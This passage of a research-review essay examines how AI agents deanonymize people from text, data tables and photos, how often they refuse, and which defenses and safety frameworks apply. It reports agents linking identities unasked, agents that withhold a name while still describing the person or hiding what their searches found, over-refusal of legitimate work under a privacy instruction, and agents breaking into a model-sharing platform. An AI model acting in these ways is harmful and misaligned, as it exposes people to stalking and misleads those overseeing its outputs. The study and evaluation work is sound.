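|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless analysis | 40% | 13% | 77% |
| Find any match | 48% | 85% | 92% |
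| Find a named target | 72% | 85% | 98% |

Under the harmless framing, Claude 4.5 identified the person in 70% to 80% of cases, depending on the type of clue, and GPT-5 did so in 0% to 25%. No model refused a harmless request. GPT-5's rate was low because it usually did the analysis without working out who anyone was. It averaged 0.87 out of 1 on the task, compared with 0.97 for Claude.

The test seems to encourage linking. Ko and colleagues rejected any scenario that an analyst could solve with only one of the tables, and they describe the scripted conversations as eliciting a guess about identity. Claude's high rate could therefore partly reflect the design. But GPT-5 had the same tables and script, and its result shows that an agent could complete most of the task without linking anyone.

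When explicitly asked to identify someone, the three models refused in only 19 of 360 cases, about 5%. Ko and colleagues see this as a failure of the models' safeguards. That seems too harsh, because every scenario gave the user a plausible job and a reason to have both tables. A fraud investigator, for example, may be entitled to an answer. The result for harmless requests is more worrying, because the user had not asked for anyone's identity.

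GPT-5 and o4-mini may be more likely to refuse when a request combines location data with a named target. When the rare details were places and times and the user named a target, GPT-5 refused 5 of 20 requests and o4-mini refused 4. With the same tables but no named target, neither model refused any. GPT-5 made 18 successful links without a named target and 13 with one. Ko and colleagues suggest that locations combined with a name look like tracking, which safety training covers more heavily, while shopping habits look like routine analysis. Twenty cases per model are too few to be sure, and Claude refused four requests to find any match but none to find a named target.

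### Asking who wrote a text

Desai and colleagues asked models directly who had written a text, and the models rarely refused. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 refused most often, on fewer than 2% of documents. This count includes responses that Anthropic's own systems blocked (24 from Fable and 30 from Opus). All but six of these 54 blocks were on published peer reviews. Anthropic's filters for Fable models cover biology and cybersecurity, so some of the blocks may have been a response to the science in the reviews rather than to the request for a name.

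The models also gave some answers that named nobody but were closer to abstentions than refusals. Fable called the author anonymous 151 times, usually because it found too little evidence. Counting such answers, Fable named nobody for 6.9% of documents and Opus named nobody for 6.0%. Of Fable's 162 written refusals and "anonymous" answers, only 50 mentioned privacy or the danger of naming the wrong person. The models seem to have mostly treated authorship as a question of evidence.

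The refusal rate also depended on how the researchers reached the model. Through the API, which lets other programs send text to a model, Fable gave no answer for 14 of 1,258 Reddit comments, or 1.1%. Through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it gave no answer for 323 of the same comments, or 26%. Products usually add their own instructions to the user's, which may explain the difference. Testing only one route would give a misleading picture of the other. Someone building a doxxing tool would probably use the API, the more permissive route.

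### Instructions to protect privacy

A company that builds a product on a model can add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's messages. Ko and colleagues used one to instruct their agents not to link records across the tables, and to refuse requests to identify a specific person and offer aggregate statistics instead.

| Request | GPT-5, people linked | GPT-5, task score | Claude 4.5, people linked | Claude 4.5, task score |
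|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless analysis | 13% → 0% | 0.87 → 0.77 | 77% → 7% | 0.97 → 0.92 |
| Find any match | 85% → 0% | 0.85 → 0.79 | 92% → 7% | 0.98 → 0.82 |
| Find a named target | 85% → 2% | 0.87 → 0.82 | 98% → 3% | 0.99 → 0.45 |

The instruction nearly eliminated linking by both models, though o4-mini still found 20% of the named targets. With the instruction, Claude's task score fell from 0.99 to 0.45 when the request named a target. Ko and colleagues attribute this drop to over-refusal, meaning that Claude declined legitimate work along with the harmful part. GPT-5 kept a score of 0.82 while finding almost none of the targets, so most of the scored work evidently did not depend on finding them. However, the instruction explicitly told the agents to refuse such requests, so some of Claude's lost score may come from following it.

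The instruction worked better for harmless requests. The share of people Claude linked fell by 70 percentage points, while its task score fell by only 0.05. A company whose agents analyze customer data could probably prevent most accidental identification this way with little loss in task performance.

Wen and Li tested a similar instruction on open-web identification, using 143 of the synthetic AgentDoxx interviews and 12 model configurations. The instruction cut average accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%. The starting accuracy is high because at least one configuration had already identified the person in each of these interviews.

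| Configuration | Right name, no privacy instruction | Right name, with instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, highest reasoning effort | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 90.2% | 2.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.2% | 7.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 84.6% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, no reasoning | 86.0% | 13.3% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 97.2% | 24.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97.2% | 50.3% |
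| GPT-4.1 Mini | 42.0% | 38.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini, minimal effort | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 42.7% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, no search | 11.2% | 6.3% |

Hardly any of these models were close to the average. Some almost stopped naming people, while others kept naming them as before. Reasoning seems to explain part of the difference. The instruction cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy by 73 percentage points at high reasoning effort but by less than four at minimal effort, and it had little effect on GPT-4.1 Mini or Llama-4 Maverick, which don't reason before answering. But reasoning can't explain all of the difference, because Gemini 3.7 Flash still named half the people.

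The left-hand column also shows that the strongest models rarely refuse when they have no such instruction. All of them were told to identify the interviewee, and Kimi K3 named the right person 97.2% of the time, so it refused at most 2.8% of the requests.

Agents that ignored the instruction often named the wrong people. Across all configurations, they named somebody in 727 of 1,716 attempts. Accuracy over all attempts was 21.6%, so about 370 of those answers included the right person and roughly half did not. Llama-4 Maverick named somebody for 139 of the 143 interviews and was wrong about half the time.

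The instruction only protects people from users who can't remove it. It could help if greylag's former husband uses a company's chatbot, but not if he runs Kimi K3 himself and leaves the instruction out.

### Names that agents find but withhold

In the other 989 attempts, the agents gave no name, but in 58% of these they still described the person in some detail, including occupation, employer, field of research and other distinguishing facts. One answer withheld the name but gave a researcher's specialty, two named institutions and an unusual type of post, all of which anyone could type into a search engine. Similarly, models that refused to say where a photograph was taken usually went on to list the clues to its location.

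The search trajectories show that in 37% of the attempts that ended without a name, the name had already appeared in the pages the agent retrieved. One agent sent eight queries, two of which contained the person's real name, and received eight pages that named the person. It then returned an empty list, so someone who read only the answer would have concluded that the instruction had worked.

Without the instruction, agents gave the right name about 91% of the time once it had appeared in their search results. If they had done the same with the instruction, overall accuracy would have been about 41%, nearly double the reported 21.6%. This rough estimate suggests that the instruction hid nearly half of the agents' identifications, though a name in the search results doesn't prove that the agent had worked out who the interviewee was.

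The instruction did change how the agents searched. The person's name appeared in the results of 43.8% of attempts, down from 76.6% without it. The effect varied by model. GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest effort and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0% under the instruction, but Terra retrieved the person's name for 18% of the interviews and Gemini for 62%. Gemini also described the identifying evidence in nearly every answer that withheld a name, while Terra returned nothing. A test that graded only the names would rate the two models as equally safe.

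This is why evaluators need to read the trajectory as well as the answer. Many chatbots list the web pages they consulted, and anyone who runs an agent on their own computer can save every page it opens. The queries can also expose people. A search company that receives a real name alongside details from an anonymous interview could link the two, whatever the agent tells its user.

### What developers test

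The ChatGPT agent report of July 2025 found that 93.2% of the agent's responses were safe in difficult conversations involving personal data, compared with 92.5% for o3, an earlier model. On easier requests, the agent scored 99.6% and 98.8% for two categories of personal data. It also refused 98.5% of privacy-invasive tasks. OpenAI had trained it not to look up or infer personal data "over which people have high expectations of privacy".

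That rule depends on the type of information requested, so the agent can apply it without knowing why someone is asking. But it works better for medical records than for greylag's case. Her workplace and her choir's member list may both be public, and few people would expect either to be private, so only their link to her forum account is secret.

These scores are more than a year old. The main table of harmful requests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) has eight categories: violent and nonviolent illicit behavior, extremism, hate, self-harm, gore, sexual content, and sexual content involving minors. None covers personal data, and the table of contents lists no section on privacy. Requests for help with stalking might count as illicit behavior, where the flagship model, Sol, scored 93.4% for violent and 98.7% for nonviolent cases, but the table doesn't list them separately. Wen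 and Li's test of Terra, which the same card covers, gives some idea of how a model in this family behaves. When told to identify people, Terra named 95.1% of the sampled interviewees, so it can't have refused often.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a more suitable kind of test, which grades the safety of an agent's actions as well as its final response. An agent that found greylag and then withheld her name could fail such a test. OpenAI reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at recognizing potential harm in these tasks. OpenAI's summary of the results mentions planning a violent attack and committing fraud as examples of the harmful requests, but not searching for a person.

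Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, also from September, covers two configurations of one model that differ only in their safeguards. One set of test conversations concerns tracking and surveillance. Anthropic had revised this set for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 5, to reflect new threats. The company's policy experts describe a fictional user, including the user's aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user over several turns. The score is the share of conversations in which the tested model behaves appropriately throughout.

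Without a system prompt, the new model did worse on tracking and surveillance than its predecessor, Mythos 5. Anthropic charts the scores but gives no figure for the decline in the text. It reports that the system prompt on claude.ai, its consumer chatbot, improved results across subjects, but the largest gains it mentions were on self-harm, child safety and biological weapons. Anthropic doesn't mention web search when describing the test, so the scores may show whether Claude would advise a stalker but not whether it would carry out the search itself.

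Anthropic's reviewers also noticed that the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. Both behaviors would matter in a search for a person. For example, the agent may already have found the person's address by the time the user's purpose becomes clear.

A new Anthropic test on influence operations includes conversations in which the user wants profiles of dissidents and activists. It has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each, and graders count partial help as harmful. The same rule would suit identification tests, because it would penalize an answer that describes someone in detail and leaves out only the name.

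For xAI's Grok, which gave investigators advice on stalking, McGlynn and colleagues found no sign of a published test on the subject.

Most of these scores also measure only one conversation, whereas a stalker can try again after a refusal and needs to succeed only once. In some of its jailbreak tests, OpenAI already counts a model as passing only if it gives no harmful help in any of a set number of attempts. A privacy test could use the same measure.

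### Needless refusals

A refusal rate means little without a count of the legitimate requests the model refused, because the ideal model would refuse greylag's former husband and help greylag. Anthropic publishes both figures for single requests. The harmful and benign sets of requests each cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. The results don't include the effect of the real-time monitoring that Anthropic adds to its products.

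| Model | Harmful requests handled safely, API | Harmful requests handled safely, claude.ai | Benign requests refused, API | Benign requests refused, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

For Fable 5.1, the claude.ai system prompt cut unsafe responses from 5.3% to 0.5% of harmful requests and raised needless refusals from zero to about one in 300. This looks like a much better tradeoff than Claude 4.5's in the InferLink test, where its task score fell by more than half when the user named a target. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and refuses fewer harmless ones.

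But these requests were probably easier to sort than a request for a named person's address, which could be benign or harmful depending on who sends it. Anthropic describes its benign set as sensitive in subject but appropriate to answer, and its harmful set as clearly against its rules or otherwise harmful. The overall figures combine all 16 policy areas, so they don't measure how often Claude would refuse greylag if she asked it to find her own address.

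Evaluators could test how the stated reason affects refusals by sending the same request with different explanations: a victim checking what is online about herself, a process server with a court order, a former partner who wants to talk, and no explanation at all. If the model answers everyone who gives a respectable reason, a stalker can get help by lying. If it answers nobody, the victim has to search without its help, while her former partner can still pay a people-search site for her address.

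## What protects people when a model does not refuse?

Greylag can't choose which model her former husband uses, but she has some control over what it can find. She can change identifying details before posting text or a photo, and so can an organization that publishes her words. Websites and AI companies can also make searching harder, but researchers have tested those measures far less than edits.

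### Masking names

Organizations often use software to mask the names of people, places and companies in text they release. Wen and Li tested this edit and four others on the same 143 AgentDoxx interviews and 12 model configurations they had used to test the privacy instruction. Everyone in these interviews was known to be findable.

| Edit | Characters changed | Average accuracy | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
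| None | 0% | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Mask names | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Paraphrase risky passages | 0.91% | 48.4% | 71.3% |
| Mask names and paraphrase | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.0% |
| Remove risky passages | 2.64% | 35.1% | 54.5% |
| Replace true details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |

After masking, 85.3% of the people were still identified by at least one configuration. Kimi K3 alone identified the same percentage, so the other models apparently found nobody it had missed. Masking may have caused only part of the modest drop in average accuracy, because the researchers had chosen interviews that agents had already solved, and agents don't always repeat a success.

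Masking does so little because the software looks for fixed categories of names, while ordinary phrases carry most of the identifying information. Wen and Li's example is a job description combined with a project and a time span. In greylag's posts, the software might mask the tram line, but it would leave the blood samples, the lambing season and the joke about turning forty. However, the test understates the value of masking for raw text, because reviewers had already removed every personal name from these interviews.

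To find the risky passages, Wen and Li gave a language model the records of earlier attacks, including the agents' search queries, and had it mark the text that gave people away. They then trained a small open-weight model to mark such text in interviews it had not seen. Removing the passages this model marked worked much better than masking names, but deleted about six times as much text. The paraphrasing results are a fairer test of whether the model picked the right passages. Rewording only the passages it marked protected people nearly as well as masking names and paraphrasing, and changed about 40% less text.

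Putting false details in the interviews stopped all 12 configurations from identifying the interviewee in 44 of the 143. In other interviews, several reasoning models noticed the contradictions, attributed them to transcription errors and kept the right candidate. False details also make the text less useful for research, and they could lead a searcher to a stranger who fits them.

The averages across models overstate how well these edits protect people, because a searcher can choose a strong model. Kimi K3 still identified more than half the people under every edit.

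### Rewriting with a searching agent in mind

Li and colleagues tried a more thorough approach on the 53 real interviews that their agent had traced. In their program, AURA, a web-searching model first works out which details could identify the speaker, in addition to eight standard attributes such as age and occupation. A model then rewrites the interview repeatedly until it can no longer infer those details. AURA compares the result with the original to find the passages that changed, writes several replacements for them, and picks the version that reveals the least.

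To measure usefulness, the researchers listed 4,758 pairs of facts, each linking a detail of a speaker's background to something the speaker said. They used a language model to check how many pairs a reader could still recover after the rewriting. The table compares AURA with simpler methods, including an earlier program by Staab and colleagues that hides only the eight standard attributes. The ranges cover three attacking agents.

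| Method | People identified, of 53 | Fact pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Mask names | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, brief instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Staab and colleagues' program | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, eight attributes only | 8–14 | 72.7% |
| AURA, details chosen for each speaker | 0–6 | 72.0% |
| Random word changes, weakest setting | 4–10 | 59.3% |
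| Random word changes, strongest setting | 0 | 0.0% |

With only the eight standard attributes, AURA protected people about as well as the older program. Choosing the details for each speaker made the biggest difference, cutting identifications by more than half with almost no loss of usefulness. A version built on an open-weight model kept 76.1% of the fact pairs, and the agents identified between two and seven people.

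The random word changes use differential privacy, which adds a measured amount of noise so that the output provably reveals little about the original. It is the only method in the table with a mathematical guarantee, but the setting that stopped every identification also destroyed all the information the researchers wanted to keep.

AURA's results are encouraging, but six of 53 people is still about one in nine. The attacking agents used GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, none of which was among the best performers on AgentDoxx, and the agents had no instructions for dealing with rewritten text. Li and colleagues say their results don't establish protection against future models. AURA's first step can also compromise privacy by sending details from a confidential interview to a search company.

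### Disguising a writing style

Other software is meant to hide how someone writes. In *I Am No One*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) had a small language model describe an author's sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation from five samples, then rewrite other texts to suppress those habits. They tested the rewritten texts on programs trained to recognize ten bloggers or nine writers of Google reviews.

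The programs' F1 score fell from 0.66 to 0.26 for the bloggers and from 0.77 to 0.21 for the reviewers. When Khan and colleagues retrained the second program on rewritten reviews, its score rose to 0.35, so an attacker who adapts can recover some of the lost accuracy. That score is well above the roughly 0.11 expected from guessing among nine people. The researchers note that part of the original drop may come from lost content rather than disguised style.

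Paraphrasing could help greylag if her manager compared an anonymous letter with emails from nine colleagues. It would help less against a model that recognizes her from what she writes about, which is probably why Claude Opus 5.5 kept 38% to 90% of its original accuracy on paraphrased text in Desai and colleagues' test.

Rewriting prompts barely protected people who sent them to a chatbot through an anonymizing service. Pham and colleagues tested one program that makes everyone's style more formal and another that replaces identifying details and removes habits such as emoji and catchphrases. An AI company could still match the anonymous conversations to earlier ones about as well as it could without the rewriting, because the matching relies mostly on meaning, which these programs are designed to preserve.

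Rewriting also helps less when someone has many conversations. Suppose someone has 20 conversations, each with an independent 10% chance of identifying her. The chance that at least one identifies her is 88%. Rewriting that halves the risk for each conversation lowers that chance only to 64%.

Pham and colleagues also designed a defense that adds a misleading passage to each conversation to make the matching program misclassify the topic. The defense made conversations harder to group by author but did not meaningfully reduce the number of people identified. The researchers acknowledge that a company could get around the defense by checking for such passages.

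### Editing photographs

Erasing clues from a photograph has the same weakness as masking names. In two studies, the models relied on the clues that were left. When Shi and colleagues removed the details most likely to reveal a location, GPT-5 mini still placed 44.0% of the photos within 25 km of their true location, compared with 48.4% before. Xu and colleagues covered the most revealing clue with a white patch, and o3's success rate at naming the city fell only from 28.6% to 25.4%.

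Planting false clues works better. Shi and colleagues' program, GeoShift, looks for a distant place with similar scenery and changes small details in the photo to match it. In one photo of a ship, it replaced an American flag with an Australian one and the word "Berkeley" with "Sydney". Processing each photo costs 3 to 6 cents and takes less than a minute.

Wang and colleagues make slight changes throughout an image, without altering the visible scene, to make a geolocation program predict the wrong place. These changes also mislead commercial models.

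| Method | Model | Within 1 km | Within 25 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| False clues, ordinary photos worldwide | Gemini 3 Flash | 25.7% → 3.8% | 58.5% → 12.0% |
| False clues, ordinary photos worldwide | GPT-5 mini | 17.0% → 2.5% | 48.4% → 9.1% |
| Slight changes, people at home in California | GPT-5 | 19.1% → 2.3% | 59.3% → 33.2% |
| Slight changes, people at home in California | Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.4% → 2.3% | 56.8% → 35.6% |

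Both methods hide the street well, but the slight changes often leave the city exposed. That may still protect greylag if her former husband already knows the city and is looking for her new street, but it would not if she had moved to another city to escape him.

Xu and colleagues' program tests removing, replacing and adding a clue in a photo, then keeps whichever version moves o3's location guess the farthest. The edits also worked on models that weren't used to choose them, cutting GPT-5's success at naming the city from 32.2% to 9.5%. Twenty volunteers judged 85.4% of the edited photos natural, compared with 98.1% of the originals. The researchers did not test the defense against an attacker who knew about it.

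GeoShift's protection weakened when Shi and colleagues let the attacker succeed with any of three guesses. Gemini 3 Flash then came within 25 km for 23.6% of the edited photos, up from 12.0%, and GPT-5 mini for 27.1%, up from 9.1%. Some of that increase comes from having more guesses, but a stalker can also check three places. Telling the models to ignore conflicting clues helped them less than allowing three guesses. Even without such instructions, the attacking model had noticed an inconsistency and rejected the false clues in 65% of the cases where GeoShift failed.

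Wang and colleagues tested their photo protection method against software that cleans an image by adding noise and reconstructing it. On a set of their most vulnerable photos, cleaning cut GPT-5's average error from 194 km to 50 km and Claude Opus 4.5's from 135 km to 43 km. But these averages overstate the attacker's gain, because cleaning also damages genuine clues. GPT-5 placed 20% of the protected photos within 25 km before cleaning and 23% after, compared with 57% of the originals. Cleaning helped Claude more, raising the share of protected photos it placed within 1 km from zero to 13%, compared with 23% of the originals.

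Someone who posts many pictures of one place is harder to protect. If GeoShift makes each picture point to a different false location, an attacker can compare them and discard the clues that don't match. Shi and colleagues suggest making the whole set point to the same false location, but they have not tested this. Wang and colleagues report that their protection still worked when an attacker combined three photos taken within 25 meters of each other. Neither method helps if a neighbor posts an unedited picture of the same street, and neither was designed to stop a face-search service from recognizing greylag.

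### What websites and AI companies can do

Lermen and colleagues recommend that platforms limit how quickly programs can download users' posts, detect automated scraping and restrict bulk exports. These measures should make bulk matching harder, since it requires the post histories of many users. They would do little to protect greylag, whose former husband needs only one account's posts and can read them like any other visitor. They also wouldn't affect copies that other people have already made.

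They are pessimistic about monitoring by AI companies, because each step of their method looks like ordinary use and companies can't monitor open-weight models that people run privately.

A company could look for patterns across an account's requests instead of judging each one separately. An account that summarized 10,000 forum users and compared them with a list of employees would stand out, though the company might then have to work out whether the account belonged to a recruiter. Monitoring would work much less well against a stalker, whose search for one person might take a few minutes. It also requires the company to examine private conversations, and Pham and colleagues' results show that a company can identify people from an archive of past conversations.

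Search companies could do some of the monitoring, because an open-weight model still needs a search service to look someone up on the live web. But they would see only the queries, which might look no different from a genealogist's, and there would be no queries to see if the model named someone from memory.

People-search sites are a more direct target because they sell the addresses a stalker wants. Removing greylag's entry would not stop an agent from linking her name to her forum account, but it could stop the agent from using her name to find her home address. No agent study appears to have measured how much removal helps.

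### Posting less

The bulk-matching results suggest that posting less helps, since the film fans whose two accounts had the least in common were by far the hardest to link. What someone posts also matters. If greylag had never mentioned the sheep farm or the choir, ten people would fit her posts instead of one. That might stop a stranger from identifying her, but a manager who knows all ten could probably guess which one complains about the night shifts.

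This protection also burdens the people who most need anonymity. Someone asking for advice about an illness or a violent partner often has to give the details that make the situation unusual. She also has to start protecting herself early, because deleting a post doesn't remove archived copies or what a model learned from it. A company can withdraw a model it hosts, but nobody can recall the downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

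Edited text has a related problem, because it stays the same while models improve. A rewrite that defeats today's agents may fail against next year's, and by then other people will have saved copies. Li and colleagues therefore advise organizations to test a text against several attacking models before releasing it, and to tell participants what risk remains.

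## Should deanonymization be a dangerous-capability threshold?

For a few risks, AI developers have promised to test each new model and to add safeguards if its abilities reach a set level, called a dangerous-capability threshold. Whether a model reaches the threshold depends on what it could do, even if it would normally refuse. OpenAI, for example, tests a version that almost never refuses and gives it the best tools available, because a determined attacker may get around refusals.

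### What crossing a threshold triggers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on its most serious risks, sets two capability levels. A model at the High level could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI promises not to release it without adequate safeguards. A model at the Critical level could create a new kind of threat, so OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

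These measures can delay training and raise computing costs. In August 2026, OpenAI had early evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks, and its agents had recently broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded to both by pausing some training for two weeks, putting its largest planned training run of that kind on hold, and expanding its monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra's release in September, confirms that the model reached the Critical level. At first, OpenAI offered its most advanced cybersecurity abilities only to a group of testers.

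Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also ties safeguards to thresholds. Anthropic isn't certain whether Claude Opus 5 could significantly help someone with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, but it treats the model as if it could. Anthropic therefore screens conversations in real time, controls who is exempt from the screening, and guards against theft of the model.

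A developer whose agent crossed a deanonymization threshold would need comparable measures. It could screen requests to find people, or let only vetted users make them. A journalist could apply for access. greylag could prove who she is so that the agent would search only for traces of her, but she would have to give an AI company her identity documents to protect her privacy this way.

### Which risks the frameworks cover

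Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on July 8, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but still used it to classify Astra in September. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union.

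Google DeepMind published the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

| Document | Risks covered | Harm it is meant to prevent |
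|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident |
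| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Catastrophic harm |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment | Severe harm |
| EU code of practice | The same four as OpenAI's governance framework, plus others the developer identifies | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society |
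| California's SB 53 | Help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or serious crimes by a model without human oversight, escape from control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident |

None of these lists includes deanonymization, surveillance or stalking. Neither does OpenAI's list of "research categories", which are abilities it studies but doesn't yet treat as thresholds. Anthropic tests how Claude responds to requests involving tracking and surveillance, but to check compliance with its usage rules.

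The EU rules come closest to covering deanonymization. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable harm to fundamental rights, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects privacy and personal data. An example framework from METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes a hypothetical developer that assesses the four main risks and then looks for any others that its model's abilities create. A real developer could conclude that identifying people at scale is one of these additional risks, though the code leaves much of that judgment to the developer.

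SB 53 is narrower. It covers murder or assault that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, but not a model's help to a human stalker. It also excludes information publicly accessible elsewhere in a substantially similar form. That exclusion would cover greylag's choir page, but perhaps not the link between her name and her forum account.

Risks that companies leave out of their frameworks may also be missing from the law. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU. Regulation can also influence which risks companies cover. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but it included harmful manipulation, a closely related risk, in the governance framework it wrote partly to satisfy the EU code. Regulators could add deanonymization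 in the same way, even if no developer did so voluntarily.

### Applying OpenAI's criteria

OpenAI sets a threshold for a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and "instantaneous or irremediable". The company does not appear to have published an assessment of deanonymization against these criteria, but the existing evidence is enough for a rough one.

A risk is plausible only if an identifiable chain of events leads from the AI system to severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A stalker with one victim can't cause harm on that scale, but a government might. Suppose a government runs an agent on 100,000 accounts that criticize it. If one account in ten belongs to a findable person and the agent correctly names half of those people, the government gets 5,000 correct names.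 At the $1 to $4 per profile that Lermen and colleagues paid, this would cost $100,000 to $400,000. The government could then arrest, torture or kill the people the agent named, including any it named by mistake. None of the studies described here documents such a case, but the criterion requires only a plausible route.

Deanonymization partly meets the measurability criterion. Researchers can score agents' answers against known names, and Wen and Li designed AgentDoxx so that they could rerun it on new models. They describe a qualitative shift in ability from GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, to GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026. This comparison probably exaggerates the pace of progress, because GPT-4.1 Mini was a small model even when it was new. However, OpenAI requires tests that closely track the potential for severe harm. The people in AgentDoxx were not hiding, so the results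 are weak evidence of how well agents could identify dissidents who are.

Whether the risk is severe depends on how much of the harm one attributes to the agent. The involvement of a human attacker doesn't by itself rule out a severe risk, since a person also has to release a biological weapon. But a biological weapon could give a small group the power to kill thousands, while a government that can imprison 5,000 people already has that power and lacks only their names. It may also be able to get the names from informers, phone records, or orders to local internet companies. The agent would matter most where those methods fail, for example when critics post from abroad on a foreign platform. Nobody has measured how many more people a government could find with an agent.

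There is stronger evidence that the risk is new. OpenAI counts an outcome as new if people using the tools of about 2021 could not have achieved it "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". The lower cost that Lermen and colleagues describe could meet this definition, even if agents are no more skilled than a human investigator. In their bulk-matching tests, the older method also found almost none of the accounts that language models could match. The evidence is weaker when the search is for one known person, because people-search sites and face-search services were already available in 2021.

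The last criterion is whether anyone can prevent or repair the harm. Exposure is usually permanent, since nobody can make a former husband forget an address or retrieve every copy of a leaked list. But OpenAI's wording applies to the severe harm that exposure leads to, which must be felt immediately or be inevitable because no feasible remedy exists. Greylag could move or ask for a protective order. Both are burdensome and may fail, but they mean that violence isn't inevitable. A dissident who can't leave the country may have no remedy at all.

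Help with stalking therefore does not qualify under these rules, mainly because each case harms too few people. Mass identification by a government comes much closer to qualifying, but there is little evidence of how severe the harm would be, and the current tests are done on the wrong people.

### Is the bar too high?

Wen and Li ask developers to make re-identification "an explicit target in pre-release safety evaluation", which is a smaller demand than a threshold. Lermen and colleagues want people to reconsider platform policies and social norms for pseudonymous posting. They point out that withholding the text, as is usually done with sensitive databases, would remove what makes online communities valuable.

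One could also argue that the frameworks count harm in the wrong way. Suppose, using invented numbers, that agents help users identify a million people a year and that one identification in a thousand leads to a serious assault. A thousand people would be injured, twenty times the number in SB 53, but the assaults would not meet the law's definition because each is a separate incident. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no single-incident rule, but a thousand injuries would still fall short of the "thousands" it requires.

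Counting deaths and injuries also leaves out people who stop speaking because they fear being identified. A woman may not ask for advice online if she thinks her former partner could recognize her posts, and a nurse may not report unsafe staffing. An agent can have this effect without identifying anyone, and no test of the agent would detect it.

The main argument against inclusion is that thresholds are meant for disasters. OpenAI says it chose a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms. If deanonymization qualified, fraud, harassment and sexual deepfakes would have a similar claim to inclusion, and a company that had to stop a release for any of them might weaken its commitments for all of them. OpenAI has not made this argument about deanonymization, but it used similar reasoning about persuasion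 when it revised its framework, saying that persuasion risks often need society-wide solutions. According to Fortune (2025), experts disagreed about the revision as a whole, with some praising its clearer risk categories and others raising concerns.

Another objection is that the ability is already widely available, since the best open-weight models did about as well on AgentDoxx as the best proprietary ones. This doesn't rule out a threshold under OpenAI's criteria, which compare an ability with the tools of 2021. But the framework allows OpenAI to relax its own safeguards if another developer releases an equally capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to show that doing so didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than its competitor. A deanonymization threshold might therefore be weak from the start.

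This objection is weaker for stalkers than for governments. A government can hire people to run an open-weight model with a search service, while many stalkers will use whatever chatbot is already on their phone. Safeguards on popular products could stop some of these stalkers, even if a skilled person could avoid those products.

I think a better objection concerns the safeguards, since a threshold is useful only if a developer knows what to do once a model crosses it. A company can block instructions for making a pathogen with little loss to most users, but it can't as easily distinguish a stalker's search from an ordinary one. A strict threshold could lead a developer to block all searches for people, including those victims make to protect themselves.

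### Testing and enforcement without a threshold

Developers already publish test results for risks that have no threshold. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5 covers cyberattacks and influence campaigns outside its Responsible Scaling Policy section. For influence campaigns, Anthropic tested a version of the model without safeguards and found that it fell well short of being able to run a campaign by itself. Anthropic also tested the finished model, which refused. A deanonymization test could use the same design to show what the model can do and how much of that ability ordinary users can access.

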